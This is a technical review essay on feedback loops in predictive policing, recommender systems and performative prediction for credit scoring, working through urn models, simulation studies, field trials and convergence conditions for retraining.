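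The algorithm produced this result without feedback, by reproducing a bias already in the records. To study feedback, Lum and Isaac added 20% to the crimes observed in each square on the days when PredPol targeted it, and included the extra crimes in later forecasts. The predicted gap between targeted and other squares widened over the year. The 20% was an assumption, and it limits the effect, because recorded crime can rise only 20% above the original record even in a square that officers visit every day.

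### An urn with two neighbourhoods

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies a simpler case with an exact solution. One officer covers two areas, A and B. An urn holds a ball for each past incident, red for A and black for B. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and visits the matching area. If the officer discovers an incident there, they add another ball of the same colour. The share of red balls is therefore both the estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that the officer visits A.

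Suppose the officer is equally likely to discover an incident in either area. The correct share is then one half, but the urn has no tendency to move towards it. If it starts with $n_A$ red and $n_B$ black balls, the long-run share $x$ of red balls is a random draw from a Beta distribution:

$$f(x) \propto x^{n_A-1}(1-x)^{n_B-1}$$

If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run share of red from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If it starts with six red and four black balls, the long-run share of red averages 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The two Oakland areas with the most recorded drug incidents had 609 and 379. Starting from those counts, the first area's share would average 0.62 with a standard deviation of only 0.015, so the old records would largely determine the outcome. The crime rate affects how quickly the urn fills but not the distribution of long-run shares.

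If the rates differ, the next ball to enter the urn is red with probability

$$\frac{n_A\lambda_A}{n_A\lambda_A + n_B\lambda_B}$$

where $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ are the chances of discovering an incident on a visit and $n_A$ and $n_B$ are now the current numbers of balls. Suppose these chances are 10% in A and 11% in B. When the urn is evenly split, B receives 52.4% of the new balls. When B's share has reached 60%, it receives 62.3%. B's share of new balls is always above its current share, and Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run all patrols go to B.

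Convergence can be very slow, however. If the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour, B's expected share is about 52.5% after ten years of daily visits and takes about 370 years to reach 60%. When the rates differ only slightly, the starting counts and early luck therefore matter more in practice than the eventual limit. The process is faster when the rates are further apart. It is also faster when the system discards old incidents, because each new ball then counts for more.

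### Adding reports from residents

Most police databases also contain incidents that residents report, and these can arrive from both areas wherever the officer is. Let $d_A$ and $d_B$ be the rates at which a visiting officer discovers incidents, $r_A$ and $r_B$ the rates at which residents report them, and $w_d$ and $w_r$ the weights on the two kinds of incident, which add up to 1. On an average day, A gains $w_d d_A x + w_r r_A$ balls and B gains $w_d d_B(1-x) + w_r r_B$. The urn settles where A's share of the new balls equals its existing share $x$:

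$$w_d(d_B-d_A)x^2 + \big(w_d(d_A-d_B) - w_r(r_A+r_B)\big)x + w_r r_A = 0$$

For the same two Oakland areas, Ensign and colleagues use estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, so the first area has 56.7% of the total. They assume that discovered and reported incidents both follow these rates. With equal weights, the equation becomes

$$-0.435x^2 - 2.82x + 1.845 = 0$$

The equation's solutions are 0.599 and −7.08. A share of patrols can't be negative, so the first area receives about 60%. The paper's formula gives −7.08 because it subtracts the square root, which is correct only when B has the higher rate. Here A has the higher rate, so the square root must be added.

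The error depends heavily on how much weight the discovered incidents carry:

| Weight on discovered incidents | Long-run share of patrols in the first area |
|---|---|
| 0 | 56.7% |
| 0.1 | 57.0% |
| 0.5 | 59.9% |
| 0.9 | 77.6% |
| 1 | 100% |

Even a moderate number of unbiased reports from residents prevents the runaway outcome, but Ensign and colleagues stress that some error remains unless the areas have similar rates or the system ignores what officers discover.

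### Discarding incidents from heavily patrolled areas

Suppose an officer spends 90 of 100 days in area A and 10 in area B, and discovers an incident on half of the days in each. The records show 45 incidents in A and 5 in B, although the areas are equally risky. Ensign and colleagues propose discarding discovered incidents in proportion to how often the officer visits the area. Discarding 90% of A's incidents and 10% of B's leaves an average of 4.5 in each.

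After discovering an incident, the officer draws a second ball from the urn and adds a new ball only if the two draws differ in colour. The chance of adding a red ball on a given day is then $x(1-x)\lambda_A$, and the chance of adding a black ball is $x(1-x)\lambda_B$. Both chances share the factor $x(1-x)$, so the new balls arrive in the ratio of the true rates. Reports from residents don't need this thinning, because they don't depend on where the officer went.

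This is a rejection-sampling version of Horvitz–Thompson weighting, a method from survey statistics that divides each observation by its probability of selection. In the example, the weighted counts are 45/0.9 = 50 for A and 5/0.1 = 50 for B. Importance weighting of old reward-model data works on the same principle. Weighting keeps all 50 incidents, whereas rejection discards 41 of them on average. B's weighted estimate is still based on only five incidents.

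Ensign and colleagues tested the repair in 1,000 simulated urns over 1,000 days, with a 1% chance each day that any given ball would disappear. They compared the area with the most recorded incidents to the runner-up, then to a randomly chosen area that had only seven recorded incidents but an estimated rate of 2.36 a day. The top area's correct share of patrols was 56.7% in the first comparison and 61.0% in the second. Unrepaired urns that used only discovered incidents sent all patrols to the top area in both comparisons. Those that weighted both kinds of incident equally settled closer to the correct shares but did not reach them. The repaired urns appeared to converge to the correct shares in every case.

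A badly skewed starting record makes the repair slow. With 609 balls for the first area and 7 for the second, almost every visit is to the first area, where the repair discards about 99% of discoveries. At first it would keep only about one incident every 15 days.

The same paper also reports 300 runs of PredPol itself, each covering a simulated year, with the software trained each day on the previous 180 days of incidents. Without the repair, the forecasts varied wildly between runs and did not settle on the correct shares, while with it they still fluctuated, but around the correct shares. The repair only filters the incidents that go into the software, so it needs no access to the internal workings. However, it relies on officers and residents recording crime in proportion to its true rate.

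### Estimating crime rates or maximizing discoveries

Whether the loop is a fault depends on the purpose of the patrols. Ensign and colleagues want each area's share of patrols to match its share of crime, which requires knowing the relative crime rates. To discover as many incidents as possible, the officer should instead always visit the area with the higher rate. In the Oakland example, 100 days in the first area would yield 369 incidents, against about 331 if the officer divided the days in proportion to crime. An urn that sends every patrol to the first area has therefore converged on the best arm, as measured by regret.

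It would still have a wrong estimate of crime in the second area and would miss a rise there, like any learner that never retries an arm it has dropped. If the police chose the area at random on 10% of days and visited the first area on the rest, they would find about four fewer incidents per 100 days. They would have to estimate the rates from the random visits alone, or correct for how often they visited each area.

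Sending every officer to one area may not even maximize the number of crimes detected. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each officer in a neighbourhood has a 50% chance of detecting any given crime in it. If area A has 10 crimes and area B has 11, two officers in B would on average detect 8.25 crimes, while one in each area would on average detect 10.5 in total.

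A police force may also care more about preventing crime than recording it, and patrols can harm residents. Lum and Isaac point to research linking heavy police surveillance with worse mental and physical health. A count of discovered incidents measures neither the crime prevented nor the harm to residents.

### Biased reports

PredPol's developers objected that the Oakland study used the wrong kind of data. The company said it did not use arrests, drug offences or traffic citations, according to *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021). Lum replied in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data were a version of the police department's crime reports. Crime reports may thus include offences that officers discovered themselves. This is especially likely for drug offences, which often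 have no victim to call the police.

The objection has more force for burglary or car theft. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), about 80% of crime reports come from victims or witnesses and about 6% from police at the scene. With proportions like these, the urn model predicts an error of well under one percentage point for the two Oakland areas.

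But victims' reports can be biased too. Akpinar and colleagues simulated crime in Bogotá using a survey in which 13% to 33% of victims went to the police, depending on the district. They trained a model similar to PredPol's on the reported crimes and had it pick 50 hot spots a day. Usaquén, the district with the lowest reporting rate, received 20.4% as many hot spots as it should have. Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported, received 126.1%.

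Patrols had no effect on the data in this simulation, so the bias came entirely from residents' reporting, and the urn repair can't remove it. If two areas had equal crime but reporting rates of 13% and 28%, a system that used only reports would attribute 68% of the crime to the second. Akpinar and colleagues tried dividing the forecasts by each district's reporting rate. This brought the number of hot spots per district closer to the correct number, but the hot spots were often in the wrong places within the district.

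### Evidence from real patrols

The main field evidence comes from a randomized trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013, described in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018). Officers received a map each day with 20 target boxes, each 500 feet square. An algorithm picked the boxes on randomly chosen days and a police analyst picked them on the others, but the officers did not know which. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, and were based on crimes reported to the police.

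The ethnic mix of those arrested did not differ significantly between the algorithm's days and the other days, either across the divisions or inside the boxes. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on the algorithm's days. In the Southwest division, for example, they rose from 102 to 208. Recorded crime in the boxes was also about twice as high, and arrests per crime were unchanged in two divisions and lower in the third. Dividing arrests by recorded crime could hide an effect if the patrols themselves raised the crime count.

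The trial is good evidence that the algorithm did not produce a more biased set of arrests than the analysts did, but it is weak evidence about feedback. Both methods ran in the same divisions on alternating days, so any records the patrols created were available to both afterwards, and comparing the two kinds of day would miss a slow build-up that affected both. Semsar and colleagues note that the trial did not examine how patrols become concentrated over long use. Brantingham and colleagues add that they could not tell whether arrests were biased under both methods, and warn against assuming similar results for offences where officers have more discretion.

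*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) comes closer to measuring the loop. In November 2019 a large US police agency using PredPol added two kinds of burglary to its forecasts, which changed the boxes officers were told to patrol. The software kept calculating the old boxes without sending them out, so Jabri could compare similar places with and without instructions to patrol. Serious property and violent crime fell by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes per shift, or nearly 30%. Calls about gunshots, which also fed into the forecasts, rose by 0.5 to 0.6 per 1,000 boxes, from a similarly low base.

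The loop can therefore run in either direction. The forecast for a box falls and officers move elsewhere if patrols prevent burglaries, but it rises and they return if patrols lead to more calls about gunshots. The agency did not track officers' locations, so the estimates measure the effect of assigning a box, not of time spent there. Jabri also found unequal effects on residents. Although fewer crimes were recorded, arrests for serious violent crime fell among white people without a matching fall among Black people.

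Only simulations cover longer periods. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore from real crime records, comparing PredPol with ordinary hot-spot maps, which mark the places where past crimes cluster. PredPol was more accurate on average and distributed patrols more fairly in most scenarios. However, inequality between neighbourhoods grew over time in all eight PredPol scenarios, usually faster than with hot-spot maps. When the simulation used only aggravated assaults, PredPol's patrols tended to shift towards Black neighbourhoods, but with all crimes they mostly shifted towards White ones. The simulation left out any effect of patrols on crime, so it could not show the self-correction that Jabri's burglary results suggest.

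Human planners can create similar loops. *Police Officers Neglect Data Selection in Crime Predictions* (González, De Martini and colleagues, 2025, preliminary draft) describes an experiment in which 182 Colombian police captains judged which of two fictitious neighbourhoods had more crime. The captains could see the number of reports and the share of crimes that residents reported. They were right 77% of the time when the raw reports pointed to the correct answer, and 41% of the time when they had to adjust for reporting rates. An algorithm that made the adjustment did not improve the average result, because the captains who most needed its advice tended to override it. For the same reason, a police force could adopt a statistical correction and see little change in its patrols.

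### Use and regulation in 2025 and 2026

PredPol changed its name to Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023, but place-based forecasting has continued. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) lists a knife-crime prediction model at West Midlands Police in England among its examples of deployed systems. It also describes offences discovered through stop and search as particularly prone to feedback. According to The Markup (2021), independent reviews were scarce because companies refused to release their raw data.

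Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban generally does not cover forecasts about places, so it does not address the loop in the urn model.

In the United States, some newer systems select people to stop. Techdirt's *predictive policing* page, citing an investigation by 404 Media, reported in September 2026 that Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity and pass the results to local police. The police then pull over drivers they do not suspect of any specific crime. If the results of these stops guide later ones, nearly all of the data will be discovered incidents, and the urn model predicts the largest error in that case.

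## Recommender systems: exposure that changes both the data and the user

A recommender system chooses which videos, products or posts each user sees, and usually learns from what the user clicks, watches or buys. A click serves as a label, and the system gets labels only for items it has shown. Researchers call this exposure bias, and the patrol records in the urn model have it too. If a video service never shows someone jazz, it has no record of that person enjoying jazz and no reason to start showing it.

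Recommendations can also change what people want. Someone who sees jazz videos every evening may come to love jazz or grow tired of it. If the person's taste is fixed, the service's only problem is missing data, which it can collect by showing some jazz. But if showing jazz changes that taste, the service is altering what it measures, and complete data would not prevent that.

### When interest runs to an extreme

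*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models both loops. At each step $t$, the system shows the user $l$ items from a pool, the user clicks on some of them, and the system updates its internal model. The user's interest in item $a$ is a number $\mu_t(a)$, high for items they like and negative for items they dislike. Their interest at the next step may depend on their current interest, the items shown and the clicks.

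The paper defines an echo chamber as the reinforcement of a user's interest, up or down, by repeated exposure to an item or category. A filter bubble is the system's selection of limited content. On these definitions, a user can be in a filter bubble without any change of taste. Interest is weakly degenerate if its distance from the starting point eventually passes every limit, even if it keeps coming back, and strongly degenerate if it moves away for good. With probability 1,

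$$\text{weak: } \limsup_{t\to\infty}\|\mu_t-\mu_0\|_2=\infty, \qquad \text{strong: } \lim_{t\to\infty}\|\mu_t-\mu_0\|_2=\infty$$

Jiang and colleagues prove when weak and strong degeneracy occur for an item that the system never stops showing. Apart from a technical continuity condition, weak degeneracy requires only a threshold above which interest always has some chance of rising and below which it always has some chance of falling. Interest that moves randomly up and down in equal steps meets this condition even without reinforcement. Strong degeneracy also requires steps of limited size and a steady average drift, upwards when interest is very high and downwards when it is very low.

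In a simple version without randomness, the user's interest $\mu$ changes with each showing according to $\mu_{t+1} = (1+k)\mu_t + b$. With $b=0$ and a starting interest of 1, ten showings raise interest to 2.6 if $k=0.1$ and lower it to 0.35 if $k=-0.1$. A user who tires of familiar things ($k<0$) therefore never reaches an extreme, whatever the system shows. The paper concludes that the recommender can speed up or slow down the move to an extreme, but that how the user responds to repeated exposure determines whether it happens.

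### A run with one user and two items

In the paper's simulations, the user clicks on an item with probability $\sigma(\mu)$, where $\sigma$ is the function from the Bradley–Terry formula. If the user clicks, their interest in the item rises by $\delta$. If they see the item and don't click, it falls by $\delta$.

Suppose a user starts with an interest of 0 in both A and B, so each has a 50% chance of a click, and let $\delta$ be 0.5. The system shows each item once. By luck, the user clicks on A and ignores B, so interest in A rises to 0.5 and interest in B falls to −0.5. From then on, the system shows whichever item has the higher estimated click rate, calculated as (clicks + 1)/(showings + 2). The estimates are 67% for A and 33% for B, so it shows A. The user clicks on eight of the next ten showings, ignoring the second and the fifth.

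| Showings of A so far | Interest in A | Actual chance of a click on A | System's estimate for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 62% | 67% |
| 6 | 1.0 | 73% | 63% |
| 11 | 3.5 | 97% | 77% |

The system never shows B again, and B's chance of a click stays at 38%. The user now has a strong preference for A that began with one lucky click.

If the user's tastes had stayed fixed, the system would probably still have kept showing A, because its estimate for A would have drifted towards 50% while its estimate for B stayed at 33%. A few more showings of B would have corrected that mistake. When tastes change, showing B more backfires, because each extra showing now lowers the user's interest in B by 0.12 on average.

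The step of 0.5 makes the effect visible within a dozen showings. The paper's simulations used steps of at most 0.01. At 0.01, a slight liking grows by about 0.5% per showing on average and takes about 140 showings to double.

### Random exploration and a growing pool

Jiang and colleagues compared five designs, each showing 5 of 100 items per step for 5,000 steps, with a random $\delta$ for every item. From the fastest drift in interests to the slowest, they were:

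| Design | Items it shows |
|---|---|
| Optimal oracle | Those with the highest $\delta$ |
| Oracle | Those the user currently likes most |
| Thompson sampling | Those with the highest random draws from its beliefs about click rates |
| Upper confidence bound | Unseen items first, then those with the highest optimistic estimates |
| Random | Any items, with equal probability |

Every design except the random one soon narrowed to about five items. The drift was faster when the system knew the user better, because an accurate system does not show items that the user will ignore. The paper says that interest in every item must become extreme in this simulation, but its theorem on strong degeneracy covers only items with a positive $\delta$. When $\delta$ is negative, a click lowers interest and a missed click raises it, so interest keeps returning towards zero.

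Random exploration slows the drift but doesn't stop it, because even the random design repeatedly shows each of the 100 items, at one twentieth of the rate at which an oracle shows its top-ranked items. A little random noise in the oracle's rankings sped up the drift, since it sometimes uncovered items that reinforced themselves faster than the user's initial favourites. Larger amounts of noise slowed it.

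The stronger remedy is to limit how often the user sees any one item, which requires a supply of new ones. A system that shows five items per step and caps each at 20 showings needs a new item every four steps. The pool must therefore grow at least in proportion to time. If it grows more slowly, the average number of showings per item eventually exceeds any fixed cap.

The simulations tested this over 10,000 steps, starting from 100 items. When the pool grew with the square root of time, to 600 items, the random and upper-confidence-bound designs largely stopped drifting, although the latter still trended slightly upward. Thompson sampling stopped drifting only when the pool grew linearly, to about 50,000 items. Adding items did not stop either oracle from drifting at any growth rate, because both kept choosing the same kind of item.

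### Retraining on fixed tastes

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated users with fixed tastes, so any harm comes from the data loop. Each of the 100 users picked one item per round, and ten new items arrived every round. Users knew their own preferences almost perfectly but favoured items near the top of the list. To pick the tenth item over the first, a user had to like it more than six times as much.

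The researchers measured how alike two users had become by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number that either had chosen. They compared this overlap with its value under ideal recommendations. When they trained each system once, after 50 rounds, the overlap between similar users rose slightly above the ideal value and then returned to it. When they retrained every round on all earlier data, every system except random recommendation made users' choices more alike than ideal recommendations did, and the gap kept growing without any matching gain in utility. In general, the users whose choices had converged the most benefited the least.

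In a test they describe as preliminary, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting the data to correct for what the system had shown could both raise utility and reduce the convergence. They also warn that data recorded under one recommender favours similar recommenders in evaluations. *NEXT* (2026) reports this problem with a video recommender built partly for exploration. The usual offline scores were a poor guide because they reward matching what people already watched. In live tests on a platform of about 100 million users, the recommender raised watch time by 0.53% and the number of distinct videos people saw by 0.51%.

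Other simulations build more of the narrowing into their assumptions. *Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems* (Noordeh, Levin and colleagues, 2020) used film ratings from the MovieLens website and retrained a recommender after each round. The average distance between recommended films, measured by their descriptive tags, fell from 6.75 to 6.30 in ten rounds. But the simulated users accepted every recommendation and gave each film exactly the rating the system had predicted.

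In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated two years of Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening with eight recommenders, retrained monthly, and varied how often users followed the recommendations, from never to always. Each user's consumption became less diverse over time at every setting. This happened even when users never followed the recommendations, so a fall in diversity alone does not show that the recommender contributed to it. The simulated users drew 40% of the candidates for their independent choices from their own past favourites, which probably explains much of the fall.

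At the end of the two years, users who relied more on recommendations generally consumed more diverse items than those who relied on them less, especially on Last.fm. On Amazon, however, three of the recommenders more than doubled the overlap between users. A person's range can therefore widen while users converge on the same products. Measured diversity also depends on how broad the categories are. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) cites work in which diversity across broad categories hid narrowing within their subcategories.

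### Live experiments on exploration

Platforms usually test a change by giving it to a random group of users and comparing them with everyone else. This works badly for exploration. If the test group helps a new video become popular, the other users see it too, and the benefit disappears from the comparison.

In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) solved this by splitting the videos as well as the users on a short-video platform with billions of users. For example, 5% of users might see only a given 5% of the videos, which keeps the ratio of viewers to videos the same as in a full launch. For one group, the system reserved some slots for new and little-seen videos. The researchers then counted how many videos succeeded after this treatment ended. Over three months, the number that passed 10,000 positive interactions rose by 48% and the number that passed 10 million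 by 54%, so the extra videos were about as likely to become very popular as the others.

The gap in early successes kept widening. The researchers attribute this to creators in the exploration group making more videos that found an audience. Recommendations therefore also change what people produce. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post learn from ranked feeds which messages spread, and that studies of individual users' beliefs miss this effect.

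Su and colleagues hid a random share of the videos from some users for four weeks to test whether users benefit from a larger supply. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the drop grew over the weeks and with the share hidden. This supports the case for exploration only indirectly, because losing a random mixture of videos may hurt users more than gaining newly discovered ones helps them.

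A third experiment tested exploration directly. For six weeks, the system ranked videos by Thompson sampling, drawing each score with a variance of

$$\sigma^2\,\phi^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\phi$$

where $\phi$ is the neural network's numerical description of a user and a video, and $\Sigma$ accumulates the descriptions already in the training data. Pairings unlike earlier ones have a larger variance, so the system explores them more. Positive interactions with new videos rose by between 1.2% and 2.6%, depending on the videos' age, and users responded positively to 1.25% more topics. The number of satisfied daily users also rose, which is better evidence of a benefit than the removal test.

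Exploration can help because users enjoy the unfamiliar items or because the system learns from their reactions. *PIE* (2023) separated these two effects on Facebook Watch by dividing users into four groups. One group got both exploratory videos and a model trained on the responses, one got only the videos, one got only the model, and one got neither. After four weeks, the combination had raised the platform's measure of strong connections between users and creators by 3.50%. Neither part alone raised it by more than 0.55%, so most of the gain came from combining them.

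A test that splits the catalogue measures exploration under poorer conditions than a full launch would offer. *The Price of Isolation* (2026) compared users who saw posts from a small share of creators with users who saw posts from 70% of them. With the smaller catalogue, completed views of exploratory stories were 19% lower, while engagement with established content was about half a percent higher. Pinterest keeps the catalogue whole and instead counts users' engagement with little-seen content. *PinEqualizer* (2026) reports that some benefit can still leak to the comparison group, but that the leak is small.

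### A sleep reminder that increased late-night viewing

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses a randomized trial from spring 2022 in which one of China's largest short-video platforms tried to persuade people to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking of videos in which celebrities told viewers to get some sleep. Each user in the treatment group could receive at most one boosted video, while a typical feed contained about 400 videos a day.

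During the campaign week, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the treatment group than in the control group, and total use was 2.18% higher. Eight weeks after the boost ended, late-night use was still 3.6% higher. Only 18% of the treatment group saw a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group, so the effect on those who saw one must have been very large for a single short clip.

The researchers' explanation is that the system had been showing some users too little celebrity content to discover that they liked it. The reminder supplied the missing label, and the system changed their later feeds. To test this, they split viewing into two parts:

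$$\text{Played} = \text{Recommended} \times \text{Conversion rate}$$

Suppose a service shows someone 20 jazz videos one month and 40 the next, and the person plays 10 and then 20. Viewing has doubled, but the person still plays 50% of the jazz videos shown, so the increase came from exposure. If the person instead plays 28 of the 40, the rate has risen to 70%. They may like jazz more, or the service may have become better at picking jazz videos for them.

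In the trial, the mix of recommendations shifted towards categories that celebrity fans already watched. Game recommendations, for example, rose from 3.92% to about 4.07% of the feed. Conversion rates rose in almost every category, and the increases had no significant link to celebrity content. Luo and colleagues take this as evidence that the system had learned to choose better videos. They can't rule out that the reminders made people like the platform more in general, though viewing of live streams, which the video recommender does not select, was unchanged.

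They also expected the largest shift towards celebrity content among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of it. The estimates fit that pattern, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The trial is strong evidence that the campaign increased viewing, but weaker evidence about why. If the explanation is right, one well-placed label can redirect a feed for weeks, but more accurate recommendations worked against the campaign's purpose.

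### Evidence for and against filter bubbles

A narrow viewing history may reflect what the system showed the user, what the user chose from it, or a change in what the user wants. Researchers can measure exposure with automated accounts, which have no tastes. They can study choice by giving people the same items to choose from, or by varying the items at random. To detect a change in taste or opinion, they need to question people before and after exposure, or offer everyone the same items again later.

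Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, combined several of these methods in four experiments with 8,883 people. In three, participants used a copy of YouTube's interface to watch up to five real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, some participants got a balanced menu with two videos from each side, while others got a slanted menu with three from the side of the video they had just watched and one from the other side.

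The slanted menus changed what people watched. Compared with balanced menus, they raised the share of liberal videos among liberals' choices by 6 percentage points and lowered it among conservatives' choices by 12 points. Random clicking would have produced a shift of about 12 points. Under both kinds of menu, participants with strong views also chose videos from their own side about 4 to 5 points more often than chance, so exposure and choice each had an effect.

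Opinions barely changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, most differences were too small to distinguish from zero, and the two significant ones were 0.03 and 0.05. The experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04. In the fourth experiment, the researchers assigned sequences of increasingly extreme videos and report only minimal shifts in attitudes overall. YouTube's actual recommendations did not become more extreme from one video to the next, and after an extreme video they were slightly more moderate.

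These results count against the claim that slanted recommendations quickly radicalise most viewers. They provide little evidence for or against the slow reinforcement in Jiang and colleagues' model, because the average session lasted 23 minutes. The sleep-reminder trial followed people for two months but recorded only their behaviour. A direct test of changing tastes would have to randomize feeds for months and then give everyone the same items to choose from.

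Earlier evidence is also mixed. Jiang and colleagues cite a MovieLens study in which both recommendations and viewing narrowed over time, a Facebook study in which users' own choices limited their exposure to opposing views more than the algorithm did, and several studies of online news that found no bubble. The review *Consensus or conflict?* finds the literature more consistent with narrowed or differentiated exposure than with complete enclosure.

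Exposure can be skewed in ways that don't match the user's views. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* found that automated accounts received more Republican-aligned than Democratic-aligned content. To check whether popularity explained the difference, the researchers calculated the skew expected if recommendations depended only on measures such as views, likes and followers.

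Petrova (2026), in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values*, reports on a study which found that X's algorithm promotes posts at odds with users' stated values. The researchers suggest that this happens because users reply to such posts to argue. If so, the algorithm is learning from engagement labels as if they measured interest.

Giving users more control does not reliably widen what they see. In *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (2026), participants could see and change the political interests that a news recommender had inferred about them. Most chose less extreme news, but some chose more extreme news. Many of those who moved to the centre ended up with a less politically diverse selection than before.

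## A credit-scoring model whose applicants react to it

A bank changes loan applicants by scoring them. People who hear that open credit lines count against them may close a few before applying, and a customer charged a high interest rate because of a poor score becomes more likely to default. The bank then retrains its model on the changed applicants, who react again. In the recommender simulations, whether users' interests became extreme depended on how they responded to exposure. Research on credit scoring and similar problems gives a general condition under which retraining converges, and shows how a bank can converge on a poor model without detecting a problem.

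Economists encountered this problem first. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because a published forecast changes the economy. In 1954 Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that some forecast stays correct after publication, as long as the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the argument for forecasts between 0 and 1. The outcome plotted against the forecast is an unbroken curve from the left side of a square to the right side, so it must meet the diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast.

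### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in the paper *Performative Prediction*, brought the idea into machine learning. They call predictions performative when they influence the outcomes they aim to predict. Their main device is the distribution map $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, the distribution of data that the bank will see after deploying a model with parameters $\theta$. The map has no memory and no outside drift, so the same model always produces the same data. A model's average loss on its own data is its performative risk:

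$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = E_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

The performative optimum is the model with the lowest performative risk. A performatively stable model meets a different requirement. It has the lowest loss on the data that it produces, with those data held fixed:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; E_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

If the bank retrains a stable model on its own data, it gets the same model back.

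In an invented example, a lender's model has one parameter, the size $\theta$ of its standard loan. The lender earns $z$ per unit lent and pays $\theta^2/2$ to fund the loan, so its loss (cost minus income) is $\theta^2/2 - \theta z$. Borrowers can do more with a larger loan, so the mean of $z$ rises with $\theta$ and equals $1 + 0.25\theta$.

On any fixed data, the best loan size is the mean of $z$. A lender that starts with tiny loans sees a mean of 1 and moves to $\theta = 1$. The mean then rises to 1.25, so the lender moves to 1.25, then to 1.31, and eventually settles at 1.33. The performative risk, however, is $0.25\theta^2 - \theta$, which is lowest at $\theta = 2$. It is −0.89 at the stable model and −1 at the optimum, so the lender gives up about a ninth of the possible profit.

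### When retraining settles

The theorem by Perdomo and colleagues has three conditions. One concerns the applicants, whose data must not react too strongly to the model:

$$W_1\big(\mathcal{D}(\theta),\mathcal{D}(\theta')\big) \le \varepsilon\,\|\theta-\theta'\|$$

$W_1$ is the earth mover's distance, the average distance that data points must travel to turn one distribution into the other, and $\varepsilon$ is the sensitivity of the map. For the lender, increasing the loan size by 1 moves $z$ by 0.25, so $\varepsilon = 0.25$.

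The other conditions are that the loss must be smooth and strongly convex. Smooth means that its slope in $\theta$ changes by at most $\beta$ when the data or the parameters move by one unit. Strongly convex means that its slope rises by at least $\gamma$ for each unit increase in $\theta$. Both $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are 1 for the lender.

Let $G(\theta)$ be the model that results from retraining on the data produced by $\theta$. Then

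$$\|G(\theta)-G(\theta')\| \le \frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\,\|\theta-\theta'\|$$

If two deployed models are one unit apart, their data differ by at most $\varepsilon$, so the slopes of their average losses differ by at most $\varepsilon\beta$. When each slope rises by at least $\gamma$ per unit, the lowest points of the two losses are at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ apart. If this ratio is below 1, retraining always brings two models closer together, and repeated retraining leads from any starting point to the same stable model.

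The ratio also determines how quickly the lender approaches the stable model. At a ratio of 0.25, the lender's distance from that model falls from 1.33 to 0.0013 in five rounds. At 0.9, the same roughly thousandfold reduction takes 66 rounds.

With loan sizes limited to between 0 and 10, the lender's example gives these results for different reactions:

| Mean of $z$ | Models after each retraining | Where retraining ends (loss) | Best model (loss) |
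|---|---|---|---|
| $1+0.25\theta$ | 0, 1, 1.25, 1.31 | 1.33 (−0.89) | 2 (−1) |
| $1+0.45\theta$ | 0, 1, 1.45, 1.65 | 1.82 (−1.65) | 10 (−5) |
| $1+0.75\theta$ | 0, 1, 1.75, 2.31 | 4 (−8) | 10 (−35) |
| $1+1.25\theta$ | 0, 1, 2.25, 3.81 | 10, the limit (−85) | 10 (−85) |
| $1-1.25\theta$ | 0, 1, 0, 1 | Never settles | 0.29 (−0.14) |

The sensitivity exceeds 1 in the last two rows, so the theorem does not apply to them. In the fourth row, loans would grow forever without the limit, and that growth happens to be profitable here. In the last row, larger loans make borrowers less profitable, and the lender swings between lending nothing and lending too much.

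Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is missing. Suppose the loss is $y\theta$, which is linear in $\theta$ rather than bowl-shaped, with $\theta$ between −1 and 1 and an outcome $y = \varepsilon\theta$. If $\theta$ is positive, retraining picks −1, and from −1 it picks 1, so the model keeps alternating between −1 and 1 however small $\varepsilon$ is.

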